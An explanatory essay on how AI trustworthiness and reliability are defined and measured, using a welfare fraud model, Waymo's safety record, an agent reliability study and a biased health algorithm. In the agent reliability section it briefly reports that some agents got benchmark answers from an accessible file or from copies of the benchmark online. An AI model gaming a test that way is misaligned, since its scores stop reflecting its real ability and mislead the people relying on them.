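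This breadth creates a logical problem, because a tenant who has never heard of the fraud model has no expectations for it to meet. ISO/IEC come close to admitting this when they write that stakeholders can extend beyond people who have "needs or expectations" for the system. Expectations can also be too low. Claimants who have dealt with the agency for years may expect lost files and unexplained refusals, and a system that produced both would meet their expectations. Members of a fraud ring are also stakeholders, but their expectation that the system will miss their fraud deserves no respect.

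The definition makes more sense if "expectations" means what people may legitimately demand rather than what they predict. But then someone has to decide which demands are legitimate, and the definition gives no criterion for doing so.

ISO/IEC address part of the problem by asking anyone who refers to "trustworthy AI" to specify who trusts whom, and in what aspects of its development and use. People can check the claim "The agency trusts its supplier to keep wrong flags below 2 percent", and it does not imply that claimants trust the agency or the supplier. ISO/IEC also accept that people with different values will want AI to have different characteristics. They mention Buddhism, Ubuntu and Shinto alongside Western ethics, and hope that a shared vocabulary will at least help people see where they disagree.

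The overview recommends risk management, in which an organisation identifies the people and interests at risk, assesses the consequences, and then decides what to do based on its own objectives and tolerance for risk. The claimants' rent would certainly come up in such a process, but the agency would decide how much risk to that rent was tolerable.

The overview's list of roles also leaves out the person a system makes decisions about. The list includes data sources, developers, producers, users, testers, society, associations that represent individuals, and governance organisations. The 2022 glossary includes an "AI subject" among its stakeholder roles, which seems to fit a housing claimant better.

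The working group now responsible for the general definition of trustworthiness has 124 registered members from 20 countries. Kenya is the only African country, and none is in Latin America. The group's official partners include the European Commission and the World Economic Forum, but ISO/IEC JTC 1 lists no consumer or welfare organisation as a partner. The membership list shows only national bodies, so individual members may still have consumer or welfare experience.

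### What counts as verification?

The word "verifiable" makes the definition stricter than it first appears. ISO/IEC explain in a note that verifiability includes measurability and the ability to demonstrate something with objective evidence, so a supplier's promise is not enough. An excellent model could still not be trustworthy in this sense if nobody had kept the records to show that it was excellent. In ordinary usage, by contrast, an honest stranger is trustworthy whether or not anyone can check.

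Some expectations are much easier to measure than others. The 2020 overview describes trustworthiness from a societal perspective in terms of ability, integrity and benevolence. It lists attributes such as robustness, safety and reliability for ability. It defines integrity partly as respect for sound moral and ethical principles, but the attributes it lists are completeness, accuracy, certainty and consistency, which an engineer could check without considering morals. It lists no attributes for benevolence, the extent to which people believe that a system does good.

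Bias has also been redefined as something easier to measure. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *What is Trustworthiness characteristics matrix?*, a working page for the experts who write the AI standards, sets the old and new definitions side by side. The 2020 definition was "favouritism" towards some things, people or groups, and the newer one is a systematic difference in treatment. An auditor can measure a difference in treatment, but the word no longer implies that anything is wrong, because even a perfect fraud detector treats fraudsters differently from everyone else. The page's row for "human dignity" is empty for all twenty standards and drafts it covers. The page is unfinished and dates from around 2022, so it is only weak evidence of what the committee covers today.

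The definition of robustness changed in a similar way. The AI glossary defines a robust system as one that maintains its performance under "any" circumstances, which nobody could verify. In the general vocabulary, published the same month, ISO/IEC changed this to "a variety of" circumstances. That can be tested, but a supplier could choose easy circumstances.

Objective evidence can also be about the wrong thing. Developers score a model against labels called "ground truth", but according to the AI glossary, the term does not imply that the labels match the real world. If the benefit model agrees with 95 percent of the investigators' past findings, the agency has good evidence that the model reproduces those findings, but not that the findings were correct.

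Evidence also goes out of date. Ferrario and Hatherley describe a problem they call update opacity, in which the same input produces a different output after an update and even expert users cannot tell why. A household whose details have not changed might pass in March and get flagged in April. There may be no usable records of the update, or the investigator may lack access to them, or may find them too technical to use in the time available. In the last two cases, a specialist could still verify the system, but the people who work with it could not. The ISO/IEC definition of trustworthiness does not require that stakeholders be able to do the checking themselves. Outdated evidence is a worse problem for systems that revise their own methods of improvement, because such changes may invalidate earlier verification, as Pu and colleagues warn.

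A fuller standard on trustworthiness, ISO/IEC 31303, has reached the draft ballot stage, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1. One of its two editors also represents the IEC's committee on dependability, so the older engineering tradition will probably have some influence on it.

### NIST's seven characteristics

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023) sets out a fixed list of seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, whereas ISO and IEC give a one-sentence definition with an open list of examples. NIST developed the voluntary framework over 18 months with more than 240 organisations from industry, universities, civil society and government. After the list, much of the framework describes a process for managing risk.

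| Characteristic | A question it raises about the benefit model |
|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | Does it find fraud, and does it keep doing so month after month? |
| Safe | Could a wrong flag endanger someone's health or home? |
| Secure and resilient | Can a fraud ring tamper with it, and how quickly would it recover? |
| Accountable and transparent | Can claimants learn that a model scored them, and who answers for the result? |
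| Explainable and interpretable | Can an investigator tell how a score came about and what it means? |
| Privacy-enhanced | Does it use more personal data than it needs? |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | Do some groups get more wrong flags than others? |

In NIST's diagram of the seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, "valid and reliable" is the base for the others, and "accountable and transparent" runs alongside all of them. Validity and reliability come first because the other characteristics are of little use without them. For example, if a system's fraud scores were random, explaining a score would be useless, and equal error rates would only spread pointless investigations evenly across groups.

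NIST must mean by "base" that the other characteristics are worth little in a system that does not do its job. They can exist without validity and reliability. A useless model can protect privacy, and NIST itself mentions systems that are inaccurate but secure, privacy-enhanced and transparent. Because NIST requires validity as well as reliability, a model that consistently measures the wrong thing does not meet the base condition.

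NIST expects the characteristics to conflict. Privacy techniques, for instance, can make a model less accurate when data are sparse. If the agency blurred its records to protect claimants, the model's accuracy might fall most for a small ethnic group, so improving privacy would make the model less fair. The framework has no formula for resolving such conflicts. The people responsible are supposed to resolve them in context, openly and with reasons, and they also decide how much risk to tolerate. This is realistic, but it means two agencies could follow the framework conscientiously and reach opposite decisions about the same model.

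NIST covers a much broader range of harms than the ISO definition of safety does. It distinguishes harm to people, organisations and ecosystems. Harm to people includes damage to an individual's rights or economic opportunities, discrimination against a group, and damage to society, for instance to democratic participation. Organisations can lose money or reputation. "Ecosystem" covers the financial system and supply chains as well as the natural environment. These categories include a tenant's missed rent, an ethnic group that stops claiming benefits, and embarrassing press coverage of the agency, but NIST does not rank the three.

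### The instruction to revise the framework

In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the White House told NIST to revise the framework and remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. In August 2026 NIST's website still showed the 2023 text, with a notice that a revision was in progress.

Revision is normal, since NIST had always called the framework a living document and promised regular reviews. Fairness is not among the topics listed in the instruction, so the seventh characteristic may well survive. But the three listed topics mostly concern society or the environment, and nobody told NIST to change its text on reliability or security. The OECD, of which the United States is a member, had by contrast added a clause on the integrity of information in 2024. One instruction is limited evidence, but it suggests that governments find it easier to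 agree on the technical characteristics than on which societal harms belong in the definition.

The revision also has a practical consequence. A company that has promised customers to follow "the NIST framework" should state which version it means.

### The benefit model under the ISO/IEC definition

Suppose the agency requires the model to catch 80 percent of fraud and flag only 2 percent of honest claims, and auditors confirm that it does by thoroughly investigating a random sample of claims. The model then meets the agency's expectations in a verifiable way, so it is trustworthy from the agency's standpoint.

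Claimants might expect only that a household under investigation is at least as likely to be guilty as innocent. But the model makes 1,980 wrong flags and only 800 right ones. To meet the claimants' expectation while still catching 800 frauds, it could wrongly flag at most 800 of the 99,000 honest claims, or about 0.8 percent. Raising the threshold would reduce wrong flags, but the same model would then catch fewer frauds and miss the 80 percent target. The claimants' expectation went unmet because nobody wrote it into the requirements, even though auditors can verify it as easily as the agency's, from the same data.

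Error rates can also differ widely between districts without changing the average. If 10,000 of the honest claims come from the district where investigators used to concentrate, and the model flags 8 percent of them, that district gets 800 of the wrong flags. The other 1,180 fall on 89,000 honest claims elsewhere, or about 1.3 percent. Honest people in the district are then six times as likely to face an investigation, even though the overall rate is still exactly 2 percent.

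ISO/IEC define trust as the degree to which a user or other stakeholder has confidence that a system will behave as intended. People in that district may be worried because they are fully confident that the model will behave as the agency intends.

If we call the model trustworthy for the agency and untrustworthy for the claimants, we follow the advice to specify who trusts whom, but a supplier could then not advertise a product as "trustworthy" without adding for whom. Requiring the model to meet everyone's expectations would not work, because the agency's expectations conflict with the claimants', and the fraud ring has its own. A fixed list like NIST's avoids part of this difficulty. Under its fairness characteristic, the figures for the district would count against the model even if no resident had expected better.

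## How is the reliability of an AI system measured?

Auditors can check the welfare agency's 2 percent target by investigating a random sample of claims. They still have to decide how many claims to check and estimate how long the result will stay true. Reliability engineering has standard methods for both, but they suit hardware better than systems that learn from data.

### The classical formula

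Engineers turn the ISO definition of reliability into a number, R(t), which is the probability that an item runs for a time t without failing. If failures come at random, at a constant average rate λ (the Greek letter lambda), then

R(t) = exp(−λt)

Suppose the server that runs the fraud model crashes once every 1,000 hours on average, so λ is 0.001 per hour. The probability that it runs for 100 hours without a crash is exp(−0.1), or about 90 percent. This probability falls to exp(−0.72), about 49 percent, for a month of 720 hours, and to about 37 percent for 1,000 hours. A server with a "mean time between failures" of 1,000 hours will therefore usually crash before 1,000 hours are up.

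A constant rate means the chance of a crash in the next hour doesn't depend on how long the server has been running. This is roughly true of many electronic parts in the middle of their lives, after manufacturing defects have shown up and before the parts wear out.

### Why learned systems fit it badly

The classical measure needs a clear definition of failure, a known mix of demands on the system, and fixed operating conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that AI agents built on language models lack all three. The fraud model is much simpler than an agent, but it has similar problems.

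A failure rate is an average over the cases a system receives, so it can change when the mix of cases changes, even if the software stays the same. Suppose a model misjudges 1 percent of claims from employees and 10 percent of claims from self-employed people. If one claimant in ten is self-employed, the overall error rate is 1.9 percent. If a recession raises that share to four in ten, the error rate rises to 4.6 percent.

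*The system changes too.* Retraining, a new data source or a redesigned screen can change λ overnight. Ferrario and Hatherley point out that people learn from experience when they can depend on a system, and that a silent update can make this knowledge wrong without their noticing. Two offices that seem to run the same system may get different results because they installed updates at different times. Freezing the software would not help for long, since a model that never changes gradually becomes outdated as the world changes. A reliability figure should therefore be reported with the system's version number and the date of measurement.

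*Failures can be hard to recognise.* A server crash is obvious, but an agent may reach the right result by an unsafe route, or produce something that looks acceptable but breaks an unwritten rule. In the agency's case, it learns that a flag was wrong only if an investigator clears the household, and it may never learn of a fraud the system missed. The number of known failures is therefore only a minimum for the true number.

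Rabanser and colleagues still see a point in measurement. They note that software reliability engineering also began with people counting defects, and formal models came later.

### What a clean test can prove

Suppose the auditors check n claims and find no mistakes. The true failure rate could still be above zero, because they may have been lucky. If the rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper limit is the value of p at which such a lucky run would have a probability of only 5 percent:

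(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small values of p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. So

p ≈ 3/n

Under the statistical rule of three, if a system passes n checks without a failure, auditors can say with 95 percent confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n. After 300 clean checks, that limit is 1 percent. To support a claim of at most one failure in 10,000, they would need 30,000 clean checks. If one check fails, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, and the same claim would require about 47,000 checks.

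Under this rule, systems whose failures are rare but deadly need very long tests. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applies the exact version of the formula to driverless cars. In 2013, crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 percent confidence that driverless cars have a death rate no higher than this, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a single death. That would take a hundred cars twelve and a half years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

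That is the best case, because it assumes no fatal crashes. To estimate a death rate of this size to within 20 percent, researchers would have to observe 96 deaths, which would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. If the cars were safer, the estimate would take even longer. Injuries are much easier to study because they are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without one would be enough. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not establish the cars' safety, in terms of deaths and injuries, before they went on sale.

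The calculation also assumes that neither the car nor the way people use it changes. The dependability researcher Lorenzo Strigini states this assumption while defending the RAND argument as ordinary statistical inference, in a mailing-list message that Jones (2025) quotes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. Taken strictly, the assumption would mean that every software update resets the mileage count to zero. Engineers usually have good reason to think that most of the old evidence still applies, but that reason comes from their knowledge of the update, not from the mileage.

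### Waymo's record and the freeway ban

Google's test cars had driven 1.3 million miles by 2015. Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, had recorded more than 270 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026. It calculates that its cars were in 82 percent fewer injury-causing crashes, or 841 fewer, than human drivers would have been over the same distance in the same cities. These figures include crashes regardless of who was at fault.

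Those two figures imply roughly 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,025. With counts this large, chance alone could shift the 82 percent by only a few points. Waymo also reports 95 percent (55) fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse, which implies only about three such crashes. That count is so small that, by the usual statistical methods, it is compatible with a true reduction anywhere from about 85 to 99 percent, which would still be a large improvement.

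The distance is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but it does not answer their question. Their figure is for deaths on all American roads and assumes a fleet with no fatal crashes. Waymo's headline comparison covers injuries in five metropolitan areas, and analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that its cars use only urban roads the company has mapped in advance.

Outside researchers have reached a similar result with fewer miles. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. The study covered about 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The reduction varied widely by city. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports reductions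 of 76 percent in Phoenix and 71 percent in Los Angeles, but only 35 percent in San Francisco. The San Francisco figure is more useful than the average to someone deciding whether to allow the cars in a dense, hilly city.

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101, south of San Francisco (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Another tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic on Highway 280. Starting on 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the department objected to "recurring incursions" into construction zones that continued despite corrective measures. Waymo replied that the Highway 101 incident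 had caused no collision or injury. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, the company then paused freeway rides in its other markets as well, having already stopped them in California once earlier in 2026.

The crash record and the ban are compatible. A car that drives into a closure and hits nobody isn't counted as an injury crash, so the 82 percent figure would be the same even if this happened every week. But it still puts road workers at risk, because they stand in closures expecting traffic to stay out.

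Rare situations also get little testing, even when the total mileage is very large. Suppose a million test miles include 30 active freeway closures and the cars handle all of them correctly. By the rule of three, this shows only that the cars fail at fewer than about one closure in ten. The other miles add almost no evidence about closures because they test other situations.

Failures within a fleet are also not independent. Cars that run the same software share its faults, so if three of them enter the same road closure, that is probably better counted as one fault than as three. The same fault could appear at any closure with a similar layout.

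The argument that the ban sends some passengers back to human drivers, who crash more often, is serious for city streets. It is weaker for freeways, because an earlier version of Waymo's safety page described its human benchmarks as covering surface streets, meaning roads other than freeways. If that is still the case, the 82 percent figure does not compare Waymo with human drivers on freeways.

### Eight successes in a row

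A language-model agent can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail at it on the next. Published scores often come from a single attempt at each task, so they don't show this variation.

One measure of reliability is pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds at a task in all of k attempts. If it succeeds 90 percent of the time and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding eight times in a row is 0.9^8, or about 43 percent. Pass@k is the probability of at least one success in k attempts, which for the same agent and eight attempts is practically 100 percent. Pass@k suits a programmer who can try several drafts and keep the one that works, but an agency that wants eight identical claims to get the same correct treatment needs pass^k.

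The 43 percent figure is correct only if the agent has the same 90 percent chance of success on every task. An agent that always succeeded at 90 tasks out of 100 and always failed at the other ten would have both an average and a pass^8 of 90 percent. It would be much easier to work with, since staff could find out which ten tasks it can't do and handle those themselves.

The evaluation group METR measures the length of task an agent can complete at a given success rate. Length here means the time a skilled person would need. METR's "time horizon" is the length at which an agent succeeds half the time. METR also calculates a horizon for 80 percent success, which is shorter because agents do worse on longer tasks. The choice of success rate matters for anyone planning to leave an agent unsupervised. An agent with a 50 percent chance of success on each task would complete eight independent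 tasks in a row about 0.4 percent of the time, compared with about 17 percent at an 80 percent chance.

### Fifteen models, five attempts each

The most detailed study of agent reliability so far comes from Princeton University, where Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. Each agent tried every task five times. The tasks were 165 general research questions from the GAIA benchmark, which involve web searches and attached files, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Where the models allowed it, the researchers turned off deliberate randomness in the output, so agents may be less reliable in ordinary use than the results suggest.

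For each task, outcome consistency is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful attempts. Five successes out of five give a score of 1, four give 0.36, and three give 0.04. Five failures also give 1, because the measure is meant to be separate from ability. The scores below come from Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, and all except accuracy run from 0 to 1.

| Measure | What a high score means | Lowest and highest of the 15 agents |
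|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The agent completes more tasks | 16.7% to 80.0% |
| Outcome consistency | Repeated attempts end the same way | 0.55 to 0.87 |
| Calibration | Stated confidence matches the success rate | 0.36 to 0.93 |
| Discrimination | Confidence is higher on tasks that succeed | 0.54 to 0.75 |
| Fault robustness | Performance survives technical faults | 0.81 to 1.00 |
| Prompt robustness | Performance survives rewording | 0.76 to 0.96 |
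| Overall reliability | An average of consistency, predictability and robustness | 0.69 to 0.87 |

Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only a little. It improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely on the open-ended ones. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a problem.

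Overall reliability has risen slowly partly because of how the researchers built the score. Robustness makes up a third of it, and many agents were already close to the maximum for robustness, so they had little room to improve. Agents also earn points for failing consistently, which is how the weakest one, with an accuracy of 16.7 percent, got 0.80 for outcome consistency. The four most accurate agents scored between 0.81 and 0.87 on that measure, while most of the others were near 0.7, so greater ability does seem to improve consistency somewhat. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate agent would also be perfectly consistent, but point out that no agent they tested came close to that.

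The number of tasks also limits what the study can show. Even if an agent never failed any of the 26 airline tasks, the rule of three would only put its failure rate on tasks of that kind below about 11 percent. Repeating each task five times doesn't help much, because attempts at the same task are not independent samples of what customers might ask.

Measuring reliability also proved error-prone. Readers of an early version of the study spotted a mistake in the consistency formula, which gave a score of zero to every task on which the five attempts did not all agree, so four successes out of five counted the same as three. The researchers also found that agents could sometimes get the answers to GAIA tasks from an accessible file or from websites that host copies of the benchmark, which can make an agent's results very consistent. They closed these gaps before the final version.

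Finally, success rates don't measure how bad the failures are. One file-management agent might fail by putting a document in the wrong folder, while another with the same success rate fails by permanently deleting documents from a shared drive. Rabanser and colleagues therefore left the severity of rule violations out of the overall score, because an average would hide the danger of an agent that behaves well 99 percent of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1 percent. On the airline tasks, the most common violations were wrong charges and refunds. However, another language model judged the violations, and it can make mistakes.

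### Does the system know when it is likely to be wrong?

An unreliable system is less dangerous if people can tell which of its results to check. The EU guidelines similarly recommend that systems indicate how likely errors are, which is useful only if those estimates are accurate.

A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its success rate. For example, when it reports 80 percent confidence, it should be right about 80 percent of the time. To test this, researchers group the results by stated confidence, compare each group's average confidence with its success rate, and average the gaps. The calibration score in the Princeton study is one minus that average, so the lowest score, 0.36, means that confidence and success rate differed by 64 percentage points on average.

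The chatbot on Air Canada's website stated, without expressing any doubt, that a customer could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline's policy did not allow this, and a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay damages. A well-calibrated system might have assigned that answer low confidence, and the airline could then have routed the question to an employee.

Calibration alone is not enough to decide which questions to route. Suppose an agent reports 70 percent confidence on every task and succeeds at 70 percent of them. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help staff find the 30 percent that went wrong. They also need discrimination, which is the probability that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. A score of 0.5 means the agent's confidence separates successes from failures no better than chance.

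The Brier score combines both qualities. It is the average squared difference between the reported confidence and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better. The agent that always reports 70 percent gets 0.21. If it made the same number of mistakes but reported 95 percent on its successes and 30 percent on its failures, it would get about 0.03.

Calibration has clearly improved in recent models, especially Anthropic's, though all the agents were still overconfident on the airline tasks. Discrimination has not improved as much. The most accurate agent in the Princeton tracker got 80.0 percent of tasks right but scored 0.54 for discrimination, so its confidence was almost useless for finding the tasks it had failed.

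These results depend on a single method, which was to ask the agent after each task to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. Methods that inspect a model's internal workings might do better, but ordinary customers of the big companies don't have the necessary access.

### Testing with changed inputs

Testers change the test conditions on purpose, because results under fixed conditions don't show how a system will behave when conditions change. Rabanser and colleagues caused technical faults, such as timeouts and error messages, in about a fifth of the agents' calls to outside tools. They also altered the format of data, for example by writing 2:00 PM instead of 14:00. Finally, they reworded the instructions in the style of hurried users, with typing errors, abbreviations and missing words, but kept the meaning the same.

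For each kind of change, the score is the accuracy after the change divided by the accuracy before it, with a maximum of 1. An agent that solves 80 percent of tasks normally and 60 percent after rewording gets 0.75. Because the score is a ratio, even a poor agent can score 1. The agent with 16.7 percent accuracy scored 1.00 for technical faults because the faults did not lower its accuracy.

Most agents handled faults and new formats well. Rewording caused more trouble, which is odd, because a person would find a typing error easier to deal with than a broken connection. The effect was stronger on open-ended tasks. An airline agent can do only a few things with a booking, so a slight misreading often still leads to the right action, but an agent searching the web may start in the wrong direction and base every later step on that mistake.

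The welfare agency could run similar tests before it changes its claim form. It could enter the same households on the old and new forms and see whether their fraud scores change. It could also check how the error rate changes on claims from the last recession, if it still has them.

Such tests cover only the changes that somebody thought of. Rabanser and colleagues say they left out large database reorganisations, for example, and they did not test deliberate attacks. Waymo tests its cars on closed courses and in phases on public roads before it expands, but they still drove into a construction closure. Many engineers therefore treat testing before release as a first estimate and continue to measure afterwards.

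### Whether the task was the right one

All these methods compare a system's results with a standard chosen beforehand, and that standard may be wrong. Other researchers found errors in 24 of the airline benchmark's original 50 tasks, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. An agent could therefore do one of these tasks correctly and still fail it. When Rabanser and colleagues removed the faulty tasks, accuracy rose. Calibration also improved, because agents that had been confident and right no longer looked overconfident.

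In that case, people could find the errors by reading the tasks. Errors are harder to find when a plausible standard serves the wrong purpose, which is a matter for validation rather than verification. Aleti, Hoda and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers* that validation of AI agents that write software must also cover whether the agent's behaviour still fits the requirements as they change. No success rate can measure this, because someone has to know what the requirements should be.

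If the fraud model is well calibrated against the agency's skewed records, a score of 30 percent means that investigators recorded fraud in about 30 of every 100 similar cases. The actual number of fraud cases may be higher or lower, and repeating the test on the same records, however many times, would not reveal the difference.

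## Why can a reliable AI system still harm society?

Skewed fraud records are only one reason a system can pass its tests and still do damage. Even with perfect records, a small error rate can hurt thousands of households, many organisations can make the same mistake at once, and some owners want their systems to do harm. Reliability tests can miss all of these problems, and some of the damage is hard to see because it doesn't fall on any particular person.

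### Individual, collective and societal harm

In *Beyond the individual*, Smuha (2021) defines harm as a wrongful setback to an interest and sorts harms by whose interest suffers. Suppose the police use a face-recognition system that misidentifies people of colour more often than white people. An innocent man arrested after a false match suffers individual harm. Collective harm is the sum of such harms to members of a group, here people of colour. Societal harm is a setback to an interest that society as a whole shares, here the interest in living in a country that treats its citizens equally. White people whose faces the system never scans share that interest. EU law uses a narrower term, "systemic risk", for dangers from the most capable general-purpose models.

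Most of Smuha's argument holds even if society has no interests apart from those of its members and societal harm is just many small harms to individuals, because the argument concerns who is able to complain. EU law relies largely on individuals going to court over their own rights, and Smuha gives three reasons why they often don't. A household may never learn that a model flagged it (the "knowledge gap problem"). If its rent money came three weeks late, a lawsuit would cost far more than the household lost (the "threshold problem"). And people may consent to a practice that benefits them but harms others (the "egocentrism problem"), for example by giving a quiz app personal data that may help a political campaign target their neighbours.

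Societal harm also tends to build up gradually and appear late, much like pollution. One wrong flag does not damage equality before the law, but ten years of wrong flags in the same district may convince residents that claiming benefits is dangerous. By then it will be hard to prove that the model was the cause. The supplier, the agency and the ministry may each have contributed a little, and none of them will feel responsible for all of the harm.

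### Incidents and hazards

The OECD's *Name it to tame it* defines an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. This may be harm to people's health, the operation of critical infrastructure, human rights and other legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. For example, a driverless car entering a closed road is a hazard if it hits nobody and an incident if it injures a road worker.

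Because the definition of an AI incident includes the word "use", a system can cause an incident without malfunctioning. If a fraud check leads to an honest family losing their flat, that is an incident even if the model met every requirement. *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) counts financial losses as harm to property.

The definitions cover societal harm less well. According to Perset and Aranda, damage to democratic processes may count as disruption of critical infrastructure in countries that classify elections that way, and as harm to communities elsewhere. Disinformation comes under breaches of rights. Equality and the rule of law have no category of their own. The phrase "series of events" allows small incidents to add up to a serious one, and a further term, "AI disaster", covers a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed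 its capacity to cope. But a slow loss of confidence in the welfare system has no date and no obvious point at which anyone would report it.

The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts press reports into 14 themes, but journalists can report only what somebody has noticed. A wrongful arrest makes the news more easily than a model that gives the wrong people priority for years without drawing attention. We therefore can't use counts of incidents to determine whether faulty systems or working ones do more damage.

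### A health algorithm that predicted the wrong thing

In American health care, a system that worked as specified caused well-documented harm. Hospitals run programs that give patients with complex illnesses extra appointments and dedicated nurses. Because places are expensive, hospitals use software to find the patients who need them most. Such software scores about 200 million people in the United States each year, by industry estimates.

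*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used algorithms for scoring patients' risk. It compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015 with their diagnoses, laboratory results and insurance claims. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile of risk and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

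At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. A simulation removed this gap by replacing healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until those at the cutoff were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the patients put forward from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

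The software did not use race as an input. It predicted patients' medical costs about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, for example, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues mention poverty, transport, distrust of the health system and doctors' attitudes as possible reasons. Because of this gap, even a more accurate forecast of costs would have underestimated how ill Black patients were.

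To test this explanation, the researchers trained new models on the same kind of data with different targets. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost, and 26.7 percent when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The model trained on chronic conditions was worse at finding expensive patients. Its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1 percent of all costs, compared with 16.5 percent for the cost model. This is a disadvantage for an insurer that wants to save money, but it matters little to a hospital that wants to help the sickest patients.

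The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own set of 3.7 million patients. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new target that combined health and cost reduced the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758.

### What followed

The company, Optum, was less accommodating in public. In a statement reported by Healthcare Finance News, it welcomed the finding that its model was "highly predictive of cost" but called the researchers' conclusions misleading, saying the model was only one of many data elements for selecting patients. Optum was right about reliability, because the product did what its specification required, but its response left the hospital responsible for using a cost forecast to measure need. According to the AI Incident Database, New York's regulators told Optum to stop using the algorithm or provide evidence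 against the study.

In May 2024 the US health department issued a rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act that bans discrimination through clinical decision tools. Health systems had until May 2025 to comply. In *The future of algorithmic nondiscrimination compliance in the affordable care act*, La Cava, Cohen and Aysola (2025) warn that political uncertainty about enforcement makes long-term planning difficult. Litigation and administrative changes have also left the scope of the protections unsettled, according to *SDOH Data as Health Care Data*.

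Researchers have also looked for ways to catch the problem earlier. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tested a method called AEquity on this case. Using 1,024 patients, 3 percent of the available data, the method could identify which target would produce the least bias, but someone must still think of the alternative targets and collect data on them. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that the algorithm would have passed a conventional validity check, because cost is a well-measured indicator of how much care people use. To catch the problem, the check would have had to test whether use of care reflects need equally well for everyone.

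A model's inputs matter as well as its target. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* returns to the health algorithm to study the choice of risk factors. Similarly, the welfare agency must choose whether to add the claimant's district to its model. Adding it will improve predictions of *recorded* fraud but may well worsen predictions of actual fraud.

### One million claims

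Now suppose the agency's records are sound and a national government adopts an improved version of the fraud model. The model scores 1 million claims, of which 1 percent are fraudulent. It flags 95 percent of the fraudulent claims and 2 percent of the honest ones.

| | Fraudulent claims | Honest claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9,500 | 19,800 | 29,300 |
| Not flagged | 500 | 970,200 | 970,700 |
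| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

About 68 percent of the flags are wrong, although the model rarely misjudges a claim. The reason is that honest claims outnumber fraudulent ones by 99 to 1, so a small share of the honest claims is still a bigger number than nearly all the fraudulent ones. If p is the share of claims that are fraudulent (the base rate), s the share of fraud caught and f the share of honest claims flagged, then

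share of flags that are correct = sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

With a base rate of 10 percent, the same model would be right in 95,000 of 113,000 flags, or 84 percent, with no change in its error rates. A supplier that quotes only the error rates has therefore not told the government how often a flag will be right.

Catching more fraud only slightly raises the share of flags that are correct. The agency's earlier model caught only 80 percent of fraud, and 29 percent of its flags were correct, compared with 32 percent for this one. Cutting the share of honest claims flagged from 2 to 0.5 percent would help much more, reducing the number of wrong flags to 4,950 and making about two in three flags correct.

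The large number of wrong flags doesn't by itself show that the model is worse than the clerks it replaced, who might wrongly suspect 3 percent of honest claimants. But clerks are less consistent, so a family that one clerk distrusts may get a fairer hearing from another the next year. If the model's mistakes were independent from year to year, an honest household that claimed for five years would have a 9.6 percent chance of at least one wrong flag. A perfectly consistent model would wrongly flag the same 19,800 households every year if their circumstances didn't change. The total number of wrong flags would be the same, but consistency, normally a virtue in a reliable system, would concentrate them all on a small group.

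### When everyone uses the same model

Harm can also arise when several organisations use the same software. If one employer turns down an applicant, the applicant can try another, but an employer that shares the software may reject them too. Researchers call this uniformity algorithmic monoculture, after fields planted with a single crop that one disease can destroy.

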